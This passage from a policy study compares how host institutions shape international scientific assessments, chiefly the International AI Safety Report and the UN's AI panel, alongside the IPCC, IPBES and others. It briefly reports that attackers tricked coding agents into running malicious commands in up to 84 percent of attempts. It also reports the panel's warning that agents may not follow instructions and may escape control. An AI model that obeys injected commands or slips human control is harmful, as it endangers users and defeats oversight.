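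But the institute had been emphasising security in practice before it changed its name. The first test results it published, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the safeguards on models, and autonomous systems. *Our First Year*, by its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, still included effects on society among the institute's tests that November but did not mention bias. The announcement may have removed a subject from the institute's remit more than it changed what its staff worked on.

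### The two editions compared

If the host's priorities affect the report, the second edition should have less on bias and more on security than the first. The table gives the approximate number of pages on each risk, calculated from the two editions' contents lists.

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and related crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
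| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour markets | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | – | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | – |
| Unequal capacity for AI research | 4 | – |
| Market concentration | 5 | – |
| Environment | 11 | – |
| Privacy | 5 | – |
| Copyright | 5 | – |

The second edition dropped six sections, which had taken up 38 of the 87 pages. It added one on human autonomy and cut the section on labour markets by almost half. Outside the list of risks, it added a section on how societies can become more resilient. It also moved the discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from the chapter on risks to the one on managing them.

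In the second edition's foreword, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say they narrowed the scope to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where evidence is uncertain and careful analysis is especially useful. They also wanted to complement other work, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The first edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, according to a footnote.

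The report lost its section on bias, as one would expect if the host had influenced it. The heading "Harm to individuals through fake content" also became "AI-generated content and criminal activity", which is closer to the institute's new vocabulary. Barnett and Finnemore's theory predicts this kind of change, but one heading is weak evidence. The share of pages on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons rose from 18 to 27 percent, but only because the report dropped other subjects. The number of pages on these risks fell from 16 to 14.

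Other changes are harder to attribute to the renaming. The longest section in the first edition was on the environment, which the government had not mentioned when it announced what the institute would no longer cover. An edition that followed the institute's new priorities closely would probably not have added a section on human autonomy or kept one on jobs.

The wish to avoid duplicating other work explains more of the cuts. In August 2024, six months before the renaming, Pouget and colleagues recommended a broad UN assessment and a separate yearly report focused narrowly on advanced AI. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, later covered the environment and human rights in its first report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But it also covered the economy and personal autonomy, which the safety report had kept.

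The narrower scope was also closer to what governments had agreed at Bletchley, but that agreement cannot explain when the scope narrowed. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already included bias, the environment, privacy and market concentration, so Bengio had used his authority over scope to go beyond the frontier risks emphasised at the summit.

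The new scope also doesn't simply match Bengio's own concerns. When the second edition came out, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the media and the public paid too little attention to how AI could help create monopolies or entrench politicians in power. Yet the sections his team had dropped included the one on market concentration.

The timing does not rule out influence from the host. Bengio's advisers for the planning phase started in February 2025, the month the institute was renamed, and planning lasted until July. The foreword mentions "extensive consultation" but not who took part or whether anyone in the British government asked for a narrower scope. Contents lists are also a crude measure of coverage, because a subject without its own section can still appear in others, and page counts depend partly on layout.

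The comparison is good evidence that the institute did not turn the report into a security assessment, but it doesn't rule out that the renaming made bias easier to drop. Drafts of the outline, or minutes showing who proposed each cut, would be much better evidence.

### The case for a national host

Speed is the easiest advantage to document. The interim report came out about six months after Bletchley, whereas after governments decided to have a panel on chemicals, they took three years just to create it. Hogarth described the institute as "a startup inside the government". When he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had one AI researcher, and less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

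Much of this speed probably comes from the report's rules, which let Bengio settle disagreements himself without waiting for governments to approve the text. An international organisation that hosted the report under the same rules might be nearly as quick once it had staff, but hiring them could take a long time, as it did at UNSCEAR.

The institute also has unusual technical expertise. Ilott and Leung report that it tested 16 models in its first year and worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pouget and colleagues call the institute's knowledge "a significant boon" to the report and think the UN would struggle to reproduce it. They may not be fully independent of the report, because the name of one of their two lead authors, Claire Dennis, also appears on its secretariat list for January 2025.

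Access to AI companies seems to have helped the report less than one might expect. Pouget and colleagues note that the process used only published sources and had no way to include confidential data. Ilott and Leung say the institute cannot publish all its test results because many contain sensitive material. Contact with developers may still help staff judge which published claims matter or find good reviewers.

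### The case against

Pouget and colleagues make the main argument about legitimacy. The countries involved were largely high-income, and the UK had given the chair full editorial control. Many governments also care at least as much about missing AI's benefits as about its risks, so they could see a report devoted to the risks of advanced systems as an attempt to impose other countries' priorities. Pouget and colleagues wanted a permanent host and broader participation, but recommended keeping the British arrangement until an alternative was ready.

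China had a nominee on the panel for both full editions, so British hosting has not kept it away. The United States had a nominee for the first edition, and a US official was still on the list in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, but the country is missing from the second edition. Its absence weakens a report about systems that mostly come from American companies. An international host might not have prevented this, since in the same month the United States was threatening to leave the IEA.

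The other objection is that the report depends on one government's priorities. Pouget and colleagues warn that national institutes remain subject to domestic politics, and the institute's renaming six months later supported their warning. The Independent reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that reviewed both full editions of the report, was "deeply concerned" about the change. He was criticising the renamed institute, not the report, whose scope Bengio controls.

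Bengio's authority would not help much if ministers stopped paying for the staff, but so far they have not. A Conservative government commissioned the report, and the Labour government that replaced it in July 2024 kept the secretariat going through both full editions.

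## The UN's scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who assess research on artificial intelligence for the United Nations. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is one of the panel's two co-chairs, so he helped lead two assessments of the same technology under different hosts within a few months. Comparing the two reports is a rough test of how a host affects an assessment, although the reports also differ in several other ways.

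### What governments agreed

The UN General Assembly established the panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and asked it to summarise existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI once a year, without prescribing policy. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes. Its remit excludes military uses of AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They choose their own leaders: a pair of co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one, and as many as three vice-chairs.

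Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the panel has no plenary, and no government approves its text. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups where the panel presents its yearly report. During its 2027–28 session, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

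Governments had considered keeping more control over the choice of members. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes a May 2025 draft in which a committee of 20 would have chosen the panel's members. The Secretary-General would have appointed half of the committee, and a "Plenary on AI" would have elected the other half. The next draft dropped the committee and the plenary.

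Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, explains the disagreement behind these changes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could guide its administration and governance, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also failed to agree on detailed rules of procedure, so the panel has to write its own.

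Without a plenary, governments cannot easily interfere with the science, but they also have no regular body for supervising the secretariat. According to Hawkins and colleagues' theory, weaker supervision should give the host more room to influence the panel than it would have at the IPCC or IPBES.

The rules on conflicts of interest became stricter during the talks. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the draft of June 2025, only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. A revised draft in July required it, and the final resolution kept the requirement. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require these disclosures to be published, though it does require donors' voluntary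 contributions to be public. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot join.

### A secretariat from seven UN bodies

UN organisations had been competing over AI before the panel existed. In *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, Lynch (2024) reported a "turf war" between the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and two UN agencies. Gill wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which hosts a yearly AI forum, and UNESCO, which had written ethical guidelines for AI, argued that they were already doing what Gill proposed.

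According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the first draft of the resolution, in March 2025, named three bodies to support the panel: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which Gill now heads. The June draft removed all three. The final resolution asks the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the secretariat to ODET and wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help.

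ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists 21 people, including Gill as coordinator:

| Employer | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications |
| United Nations University | 3 | Editing and drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
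| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| UN Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

The list does not give working hours, so the secretariat may amount to far fewer than 21 full-time posts. The resolution's wording suggests that the UN bodies mostly pay their own staff. But the secretariat also thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, for money and help in kind, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. It does not say whether any of this support paid for staff.

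UN employees help to write the report, whereas the IPCC keeps its secretariat's staff away from the science. The panel has tried to limit the staff's influence on the content. The three people who edit and draft work for the United Nations University, which handles their administration, but they answer to the panel on content. IPBES agreed a similar division with UNEP. The panel's three editors and drafters must still meet the secretariat's deadlines and share their work with it, so ODET staff may see drafts. The report describes no similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, who could also affect the content if they summarise the panel's discussions.

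ODET also works on policy. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, it is part of the joint secretariat of the Global Dialogue, along with the ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's executive office. The same office therefore supports both the scientists and the meeting where governments discuss their findings. Codex tries to keep scientific and policy work apart, and UNSCEAR's separation from the nuclear agency has the same aim.

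### Selecting the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places. The ITU, UNESCO and ODET reviewed them, according to the news aggregator Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The Secretary-General then proposed a list of 40 on 4 February 2026. The first draft of the resolution had named the same three reviewing bodies to run the secretariat.

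The host institution therefore had more say in choosing the experts than the hosts of the IPCC and IPBES do. This could matter more than anything the secretariat did later, because the members decide what the report covers. The resolution limited the reviewers' choice by requiring expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. Eight members come from African countries, and two each come from China, Germany and the United States. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies.

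The General Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members. The assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, saying the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

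The United States objected to the panel's place in the UN, calling the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In a confidential paper that Lynch saw in 2024, the previous administration had also called new UN panels on AI "premature" and suggested that experts might not reach consensus on technical questions. Yet the United States had joined GPAI at the OECD and nominated someone to the first Safety Report's advisory panel. The choice of host may therefore affect which governments support an assessment, even if it does not affect the content. American scientists still joined the UN panel, since members serve in a personal capacity.

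At the same meeting, China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Britain asked the members to agree among themselves on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish them. In August, when the assembly adopted the resolution, the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, also called for capacity-building, while the European Union stressed scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

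### What the preliminary report covers

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, just before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva. In those months it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

The preliminary report has about 30 pages of findings. The table shows roughly how much space each subject takes up, counting both the main findings and the chapter that covers the same subjects field by field.

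| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Information, democracy, human rights, children and culture | 9 |
| AI capabilities and how to measure them | 5½ |
| Concentration of AI, inequality and access | 4½ |
| AI agents, security and the environment | 4 |
| Benefits for science, health, education and farming | 3 |
| Governance | 2½ |
| Economy and jobs | 1½ |

According to the United Nations report, AI's benefits are real but conditional. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but this saved patients' sight only because a network of clinics could treat them. In an experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48 percent, and a version that gave hints instead of answers improved them by 127 percent. On a later test of what they had learned, students who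 had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had used no AI. The version with hints reduced this harm.

On inequality, the panel says that poorer countries need influence over how companies develop AI, as well as access to it. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. AI models work well in only a few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, which is spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia. China and the Group of 77 had asked for this emphasis on capacity and inclusion, and the panel's membership may also have encouraged it.

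The pages on misuse deal mostly with deepfakes, persuasion, sexual images of children and cyberattacks. In one test of widely used coding agents, attackers tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts.

The panel devotes only a few sentences to biological and chemical weapons. It says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that the size of the risk is poorly understood. It also treats malicious uses of biology and chemistry as outside its mandate insofar as they concern the military. Governments excluded military matters when they created the panel, so the preferences of the secretariat's host cannot alone explain the brief coverage. The exclusion does not fully explain it either, because the panel could still have written more about attacks by terrorists or criminals.

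The panel discusses loss of control over AI systems in the first of its nine points about AI agents and again under safety testing and security, but doesn't give it a separate section. Together, these passages would fill about a page. But the panel states the danger strongly. It says that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, that scientists cannot guarantee agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

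The panel lists the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, space, courts and financial markets as possible subjects for its shorter briefs. Loss of control is not on the list, although the panel says it may choose other subjects.

Several passages in the report would suit the UN's institutional interests. The report calls the UN the foremost global forum for cross-border risks of this scale. It describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and says that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. These passages come close to policy advice, which the panel is not supposed to give. Gill had been arguing for a central UN role since before the panel existed.

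They are the best evidence in the text that the host influenced the report, but far from conclusive. The panel says it had full discretion over the content, and people who volunteer for a UN panel may think the UN should do more about AI, whoever organises their meetings.

### The same chair under two hosts

The panel's report came out five months after the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a process with more than 100 contributors. The two assessments differ in more than their hosts:

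| | UN panel | AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Host institution | The UN, with ODET coordinating | UK AI Security Institute |
| Mandate | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Who settles the text | 40 members, by broad consensus | Bengio, as chair |
| Role of governments | Appointed the members together | 29 countries nominated advisers, as did the UN, OECD and EU |
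| Time | Three to four months | About a year, including planning |
| Main audience | All UN member states | Governments that take part in the AI summits |

Of the Safety Report's 51 pages on risks, about eight cover loss of control and another seven cover biological and chemical weapons. The UN panel devotes about one of its 30 pages to loss of control. Those 30 pages also cover benefits and governance, but the difference is too large for that to be the whole explanation. The UN panel also covers bias, privacy, market concentration and the environment, which no longer have their own sections in the Safety Report.

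The UN promotes development and human rights, and its panel wrote mostly about those subjects. The report hosted by the British institute deals with serious risks from advanced AI, which are also the institute's own focus. This difference is consistent with hosts shaping agendas, but governments had written much the same difference into the two mandates. Because the UN panel must cover opportunities and impacts worldwide, it would have less space for loss of control over AI even if the British institute ran its secretariat.

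The choice of experts is another possible explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which work on severe risks from AI. The UN panel's members have backgrounds in technical AI research, its applications, and policy and ethics, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. A panel co-chaired by a journalist is likely to say a good deal about disinformation. The UN bodies that reviewed the candidates may have influenced this mix of expertise, so the host could have affected the agenda before the secretariat drafted anything.

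Five of the nine rapporteurs work for UNESCO or the UN human rights office, and the longest part of the report covers information, rights, children and culture. The rapporteurs' agencies may have influenced this emphasis, but the agencies for industry and peacekeeping also sent rapporteurs, and the report has no separate section on either subject. The panel members' own interests explain the emphasis at least as well.

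Bengio is involved in both reports, but his authority differs between them. He can settle the wording of the Safety Report, but at the UN he is only one of 40 members who must broadly agree. If he had wanted more about loss of control in the UN report, he would have had to persuade people with very different interests. The comparison therefore suggests that a prominent co-chair cannot simply transfer an agenda from one body to another. It is weaker evidence about the host's influence, because the host and Bengio's authority both changed.

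The two reports also influenced each other. Bengio's team had narrowed the Safety Report partly to complement the UN panel's work, so some of the difference in coverage was deliberate. The UN panel then cited the Safety Report for several of its statements about risk, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Gill, who coordinates the UN secretariat, was also the UN's nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, according to the UK government. Because of these connections, agreement between the reports on a risk is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate assessments.

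The UN panel's tight deadline probably contributed to its reliance on the Safety Report, and may also explain why many of the findings are short lists. But it does not explain why the panel spent nine pages on information and rights and about one on loss of control.

### Independence and money

A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not established its independence. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The researchers complain that the report names donors without giving amounts or conditions, contains no declarations of members' interests, and does not explain how the panel chose its topics. They also say the report presents a smooth consensus, although the panel is supposed to document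 disagreements.

These are fair criticisms of a body that writes its own rules. Britain had asked for some of the same information in February. Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence of capture. Publishing the declarations would be particularly useful because some members work for companies whose products the panel assesses.

Their criticism of the agenda is less convincing. They write that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, following the research interests of some prominent members, and covers existing harms and inequality much more thinly. But the panel wrote far more about inequality, rights and information than about loss of control. Their argument about prominence is stronger, because the executive summary discusses catastrophic outcomes and the main findings begin with the rapid growth of AI capabilities.

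Tucker and colleagues also want a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, because ODET has its own policy mandate. Oweke makes the related point that UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Panel members have some protection as UN "experts on mission", who promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source, but that promise does not cover the secretariat's staff. The arrangement for the three drafters partly provides the separation Tucker and colleagues want, but no comparable arrangement separates Gill's policy work from the coordination of the panel.

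Governments created the panel without giving it new money, five months after the UN's hiring freeze began. They later approved the deep cuts to the 2026 budget that also affected UNSCEAR. The secretariat borrowed staff from UN bodies, so it could start work without waiting to recruit a full staff of its own. The shortage does not seem to have delayed the panel's first report, which met its July deadline.

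The shortage probably made the panel more dependent on donors. Two of the nine ODET employees work on fundraising and logistics, and the panel has only four named donors. Spain, one of the four, also joined Costa Rica in leading the negotiations on the resolution and offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular report. Pooling would not help if total contributions fell, as they did for the experts who advise Codex. The panel also relies on employees lent by agencies, which may want them back as their own budgets shrink. It will need more of those employees' time in 2027 if it is to consult outside experts widely, write a comprehensive report and publish briefs on several subjects.

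## How far the host explains the differences

The table compares the eight bodies. Its third column covers the people who draft the analysis or supervise the drafting, many of whom do not work for the host.

| Body | Host | Who employs the analytical staff | Who approves the programme | Documented effect of the host on the agenda | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | WMO | Authors' institutions; governments that fund support units | Plenary | None on scientific content; the WMO and UNEP kept control of the secretary's post | Good on the post, thin on content |
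| Codex | FAO | Governments and the experts' own institutions | Commission of governments | None traced to the FAO; a shortage at the WHO delayed work on dioxins | Good on the delay |
| UNSCEAR | UNEP | UNEP, for staff who supervise drafts; experts' institutions | The Committee | Evaluations postponed for lack of staff | Good on the delay, moderate on UNEP's share of the blame |
| IPBES | UNEP | Authors' institutions; organisations that house support units | Plenary | None found | Weak, because no serious dispute has tested the rules |
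| IEA | OECD | The OECD formally, under the IEA's own managers | Governing board | Limits on who can join; none found on subjects | Moderate |
| GPAI | OECD | National centres until 2024, mainly the OECD since | Plenary | Topics moved closer to the OECD's own | Moderate, because governments also changed the rules |
| AI Safety Report | UK AI Security Institute | Mostly universities, research institutes and think tanks | The chair | Possibly the loss of the section on bias | Weak |
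| UN panel on AI | UN, with ODET coordinating | UN bodies and the members' employers | The panel's 40 members | Possibly the passages that favour a larger UN role | Weak |

UNEP and the OECD each host two of the bodies, so bodies with the same host can be compared. UNEP's two have fared very differently. IPBES pays its staff from its own trust fund, and its members set out in writing what UNEP may not decide. UNSCEAR depends on the UN's regular budget and has no up-to-date agreement with UNEP. The OECD formally employs the analysts at both the IEA and GPAI, but the IEA's analysts work for managers who answer to a separate board. Of these two bodies, only GPAI saw its topics move towards the OECD's.

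These comparisons suggest that the terms of hosting matter more than which institution is the host. But they cover only two pairs of bodies, and the bodies in each pair also differ in age, size and subject. Funding, mandates and leadership could explain much of the difference that hosting does not.

### Control through money

If governments set the agenda through the budget, it may matter little who employs the secretariat. *Follow the Money* (Chasek and Wagner, 2024) examines this kind of control in three environmental treaties and two scientific panels, the IPCC and IPBES. Chasek and Wagner, who have both worked for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin since the early 1990s, drew on their own observation of negotiations and on the resulting budget decisions.

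Under the treaties, governments concentrated on limiting the percentage increase in the core budget, regardless of what new work they were requesting in other meetings. In 2009 the head of the desertification convention's secretariat proposed a 16 percent increase. Governments agreed to about 4 percent and told the secretariat to include options with no growth in its next proposal.

The two scientific panels are more vulnerable because they have no compulsory contributions. Between 1988 and 2017, 17 governments and organisations provided 95 percent of the IPCC's trust fund, and the United States alone provided nearly 39 percent. Only 22 of IPBES's 127 members had paid anything by the end of 2017. Both panels ran short of money that year, and IPBES's members adopted a budget that did not allow any of its three pending assessments to start. The shortage affected IPBES's agenda more directly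 than anything UNEP is known to have done as its host.

Both secretariats then looked into raising money from foundations, companies and the public. Some governments objected that this could create conflicts of interest and make the secretariats less dependent on member states. Government contributions rose soon afterwards, which Chasek and Wagner interpret as an effort to keep control.

The governments may simply have been responding to the shortage, and the sums were modest. The IPCC received about 1 million Swiss francs in the first half of 2017 and nearly twice that in the second half, so the year's total would have been around 3 million, compared with a budget of 8.3 million.

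Chasek and Wagner provide cases that help test the effect of hosts, although they did not set out to do so. The IPCC and IPBES have different hosts but ran short of money in the same year because they relied on many of the same donors. A different host would have prevented the shortfalls only if it had paid for the work itself.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to leave 66 international bodies. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists only two of the eight bodies in the table, the IPCC and IPBES. It omits their hosts, the WMO and UNEP, and classifies both panels as outside the United Nations. It also lists IRENA but not the IEA. The administration evidently judged these bodies by their subject rather than by who employed their staff.

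The list also includes the United Nations University, which employs the UN AI panel's three editors and drafters. This does not seem to have delayed the panel's first report.

The order mostly confirmed what the United States was already doing. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawals explains that the IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, so a government that wants to leave just stops taking part. The United States had missed two plenaries in 2025, nominated no authors for the current reports and paid nothing that year, although it had provided about 30 percent of all contributions in the panel's history. NASA had ended its contract for the support unit of the working group on mitigation and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by one of the group's two co-chairs. But 55 authors from American institutions were still working on the reports, and universities and foundations were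 raising money for their travel.

The WMO could do little about any of this. The IPCC (2026) reported that it had spent 6.9 million francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million. If income stayed at that level and the panel spent as planned, its reserves would run out by the end of 2028. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* blames the funding problem on both the loss of American money and uneven support from other countries.

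The secretariat drew up plans for how the panel might cut its spending. Under the most severe plan, every meeting would be online from 2027 and nobody would edit, translate or print the current reports. The WMO's charge for administrative services would stay at 300,000 francs a year under every plan. That is about 3 percent of planned spending in 2026, but it would be 10 percent of the budget after the deepest cuts. The fixed charge is a planning assumption, and the WMO might agree to charge less.

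In February, IPBES chair David Obura asked governments for pledges and stressed the gap the United States had left (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). Later that week, delegates discussed what new work to take on before 2030. They were keen to address pollution but worried about the cost (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *IPBES 12 Highlights*, 2026).

### Governments that pay little can also use the budget

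Governments that are not donors can also use money to influence a panel. In October 2026 the IPCC's members failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the next three main reports. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries wanted all three by 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate change. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). They argued that a slower schedule would protect the quality of the science and let more countries take part.

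The budget became part of this dispute because any spending plan implied a timetable. Saudi Arabia had warned in March that postponing the discussion might leave the panel without an approved budget, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). The five countries had influence because the panel decides by consensus. None of them was among the 17 main contributors that Chasek and Wagner list.

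Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session reports that governments approved a partial budget for 2027 with less than a month to spare. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, pointed out that without a budget the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. The session was online, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries could take part. A cheaper meeting format can therefore change who is present when governments decide on the panel's work. Governments put off the timetable again, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

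The host had an unusually good opportunity to influence this dispute. Ko Barrett had addressed the panel in March as the WMO's deputy secretary-general, and by October she was the IPCC's interim secretary (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). On behalf of the panel's chair, Jim Skea, she submitted the paper that set out the timetable options. Saudi Arabia questioned the paper's accuracy and procedural basis, and India objected to the way it attributed options to particular governments. Delegates produced their own options but still could not agree.

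There is no sign that Barrett or the WMO tried to promote a particular timetable. But the episode conflicts with one prediction of Hawkins and colleagues' theory, that staff gain freedom when governments disagree. Under a consensus rule, disagreement can also leave staff without permission to spend.

### Mandate and the case of glyphosate

Bodies may also reach different conclusions because governments have asked them different questions. The weedkiller glyphosate is a good test of this because two expert groups linked to the WHO assessed it about a year apart and seemed to contradict each other.

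In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which is part of the WHO but has its own governing council, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, which the FAO and WHO run together, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet.

The cancer agency assesses whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances (hazard), while the joint meeting assesses how likely harm is at the doses people receive (risk). Bleach in a locked cupboard, for example, is a hazard but poses little risk. The agency's categories, which group red meat with glyphosate, reflect how strong the evidence is, not how dangerous the substance is at ordinary doses.

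The agency found limited evidence of cancer in people, mainly from studies linking exposure at work to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. It found sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. The joint meeting considered residues in food. It could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, but did not think this relevant to what people eat. It kept the acceptable daily intake at up to 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person. Both conclusions could be correct, because a substance could cause cancer in heavily exposed farm workers and still be safe at the levels found in bread.

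The two groups also had different rules about evidence. The cancer agency uses only publicly available studies and data. The joint meeting also considers unpublished studies that manufacturers submit, which gives it more data but makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to check. Because of its rule, the agency could not use newer results from a large study of American farm workers and other pesticide users. Those results, published in 2018, showed no significant link between glyphosate and lymphoma.

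The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the disagreement. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency, which was also assessing hazard, decided that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. The two bodies answered much the same question differently, partly because they used different studies and partly because they interpreted tumours in rats and mice differently.

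Mandates and rules of evidence explain the contrast better than the parent organisations do. The WHO chose the toxicologists who assessed the cancer data, and the European agency reached a similar view without the FAO. Both facts count against the suspicion that the FAO, as an agriculture agency, made the joint meeting more lenient.

Mandates probably also explain much of the difference between the two AI assessments. But a mandate is not fully independent of the host, since Johnson and Urpelainen's research suggests that the host may have helped write it.

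### Leaders and experts

Biermann and Siebenhüner's study of nine international bureaucracies is still the most systematic comparison of leadership with other explanations. According to Chasek and Wagner, Biermann and Siebenhüner gave more weight to the kind of problem a bureaucracy dealt with, and to its people and procedures, than to its legal and institutional framework, including its resources. They found no clear link between funding and influence.

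Chasek and Wagner object that Biermann and Siebenhüner's explanation overlooks how governments adjust a secretariat's funding in response to what it does. Both findings can hold if funding limits what a secretariat can do and its leaders decide what it attempts. Biermann and Siebenhüner studied how staff influence policy, so their results provide little evidence about the scientists who write assessments.

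The evidence on those scientists comes mainly from the IPCC. The most influential authors in its chapter teams tend to have strong publication records, the backing of well-known institutions and experience of earlier assessments, none of which the host provides.

Governments take a close interest in who leads the authors. Diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released describe a US effort to have an American scientist, Chris Field, elected co-chair of the group on impacts for the fifth assessment, and to block an Iranian candidate, Mostafa Jafari. US officials contacted the panel's chair and several other governments before the vote. Field won, and the United States then hosted the group's support unit.

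Among the eight bodies, leadership explains the most at the IEA, where Fatih Birol controlled the main report, and at the AI Safety Report, where Yoshua Bengio decides the scope. The OECD and the British institute had formal links to this work, but their priorities do not account well for what Birol and Bengio chose to emphasise.

Leadership can explain differences between agendas separately from the host only where someone other than the host chooses the leader. UNEP appoints UNSCEAR's secretary, so if a new secretary changed the Committee's priorities, the change would partly be an effect of the host. The scientists on the IPCC and IPBES bureaus are elected, and the host has no vote, so the scientists' influence on the agenda can be treated as separate from the host's.

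### Which channels the cases document

Hiring and reporting lines are the best documented of the five channels. The disputes over the secretaries of the IPCC and UNSCEAR show that hosts have this power and will defend it, but not that an appointee changed a finding or the choice of a subject. Barrett's months at the IPCC show that even when a host puts one of its most senior officials in charge of a secretariat, governments can still decide the outcome or fail to agree on one.

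Money and financial rules also had documented effects in these cases, mostly delays. Most of the worst shortages, though, began in the host's parent organization or outside the host altogether. UNEP did not impose the UN's hiring freeze, and the WMO did not stop American payments to the IPCC. Hosts are more clearly responsible for slow recruitment and for leaving roles undefined.

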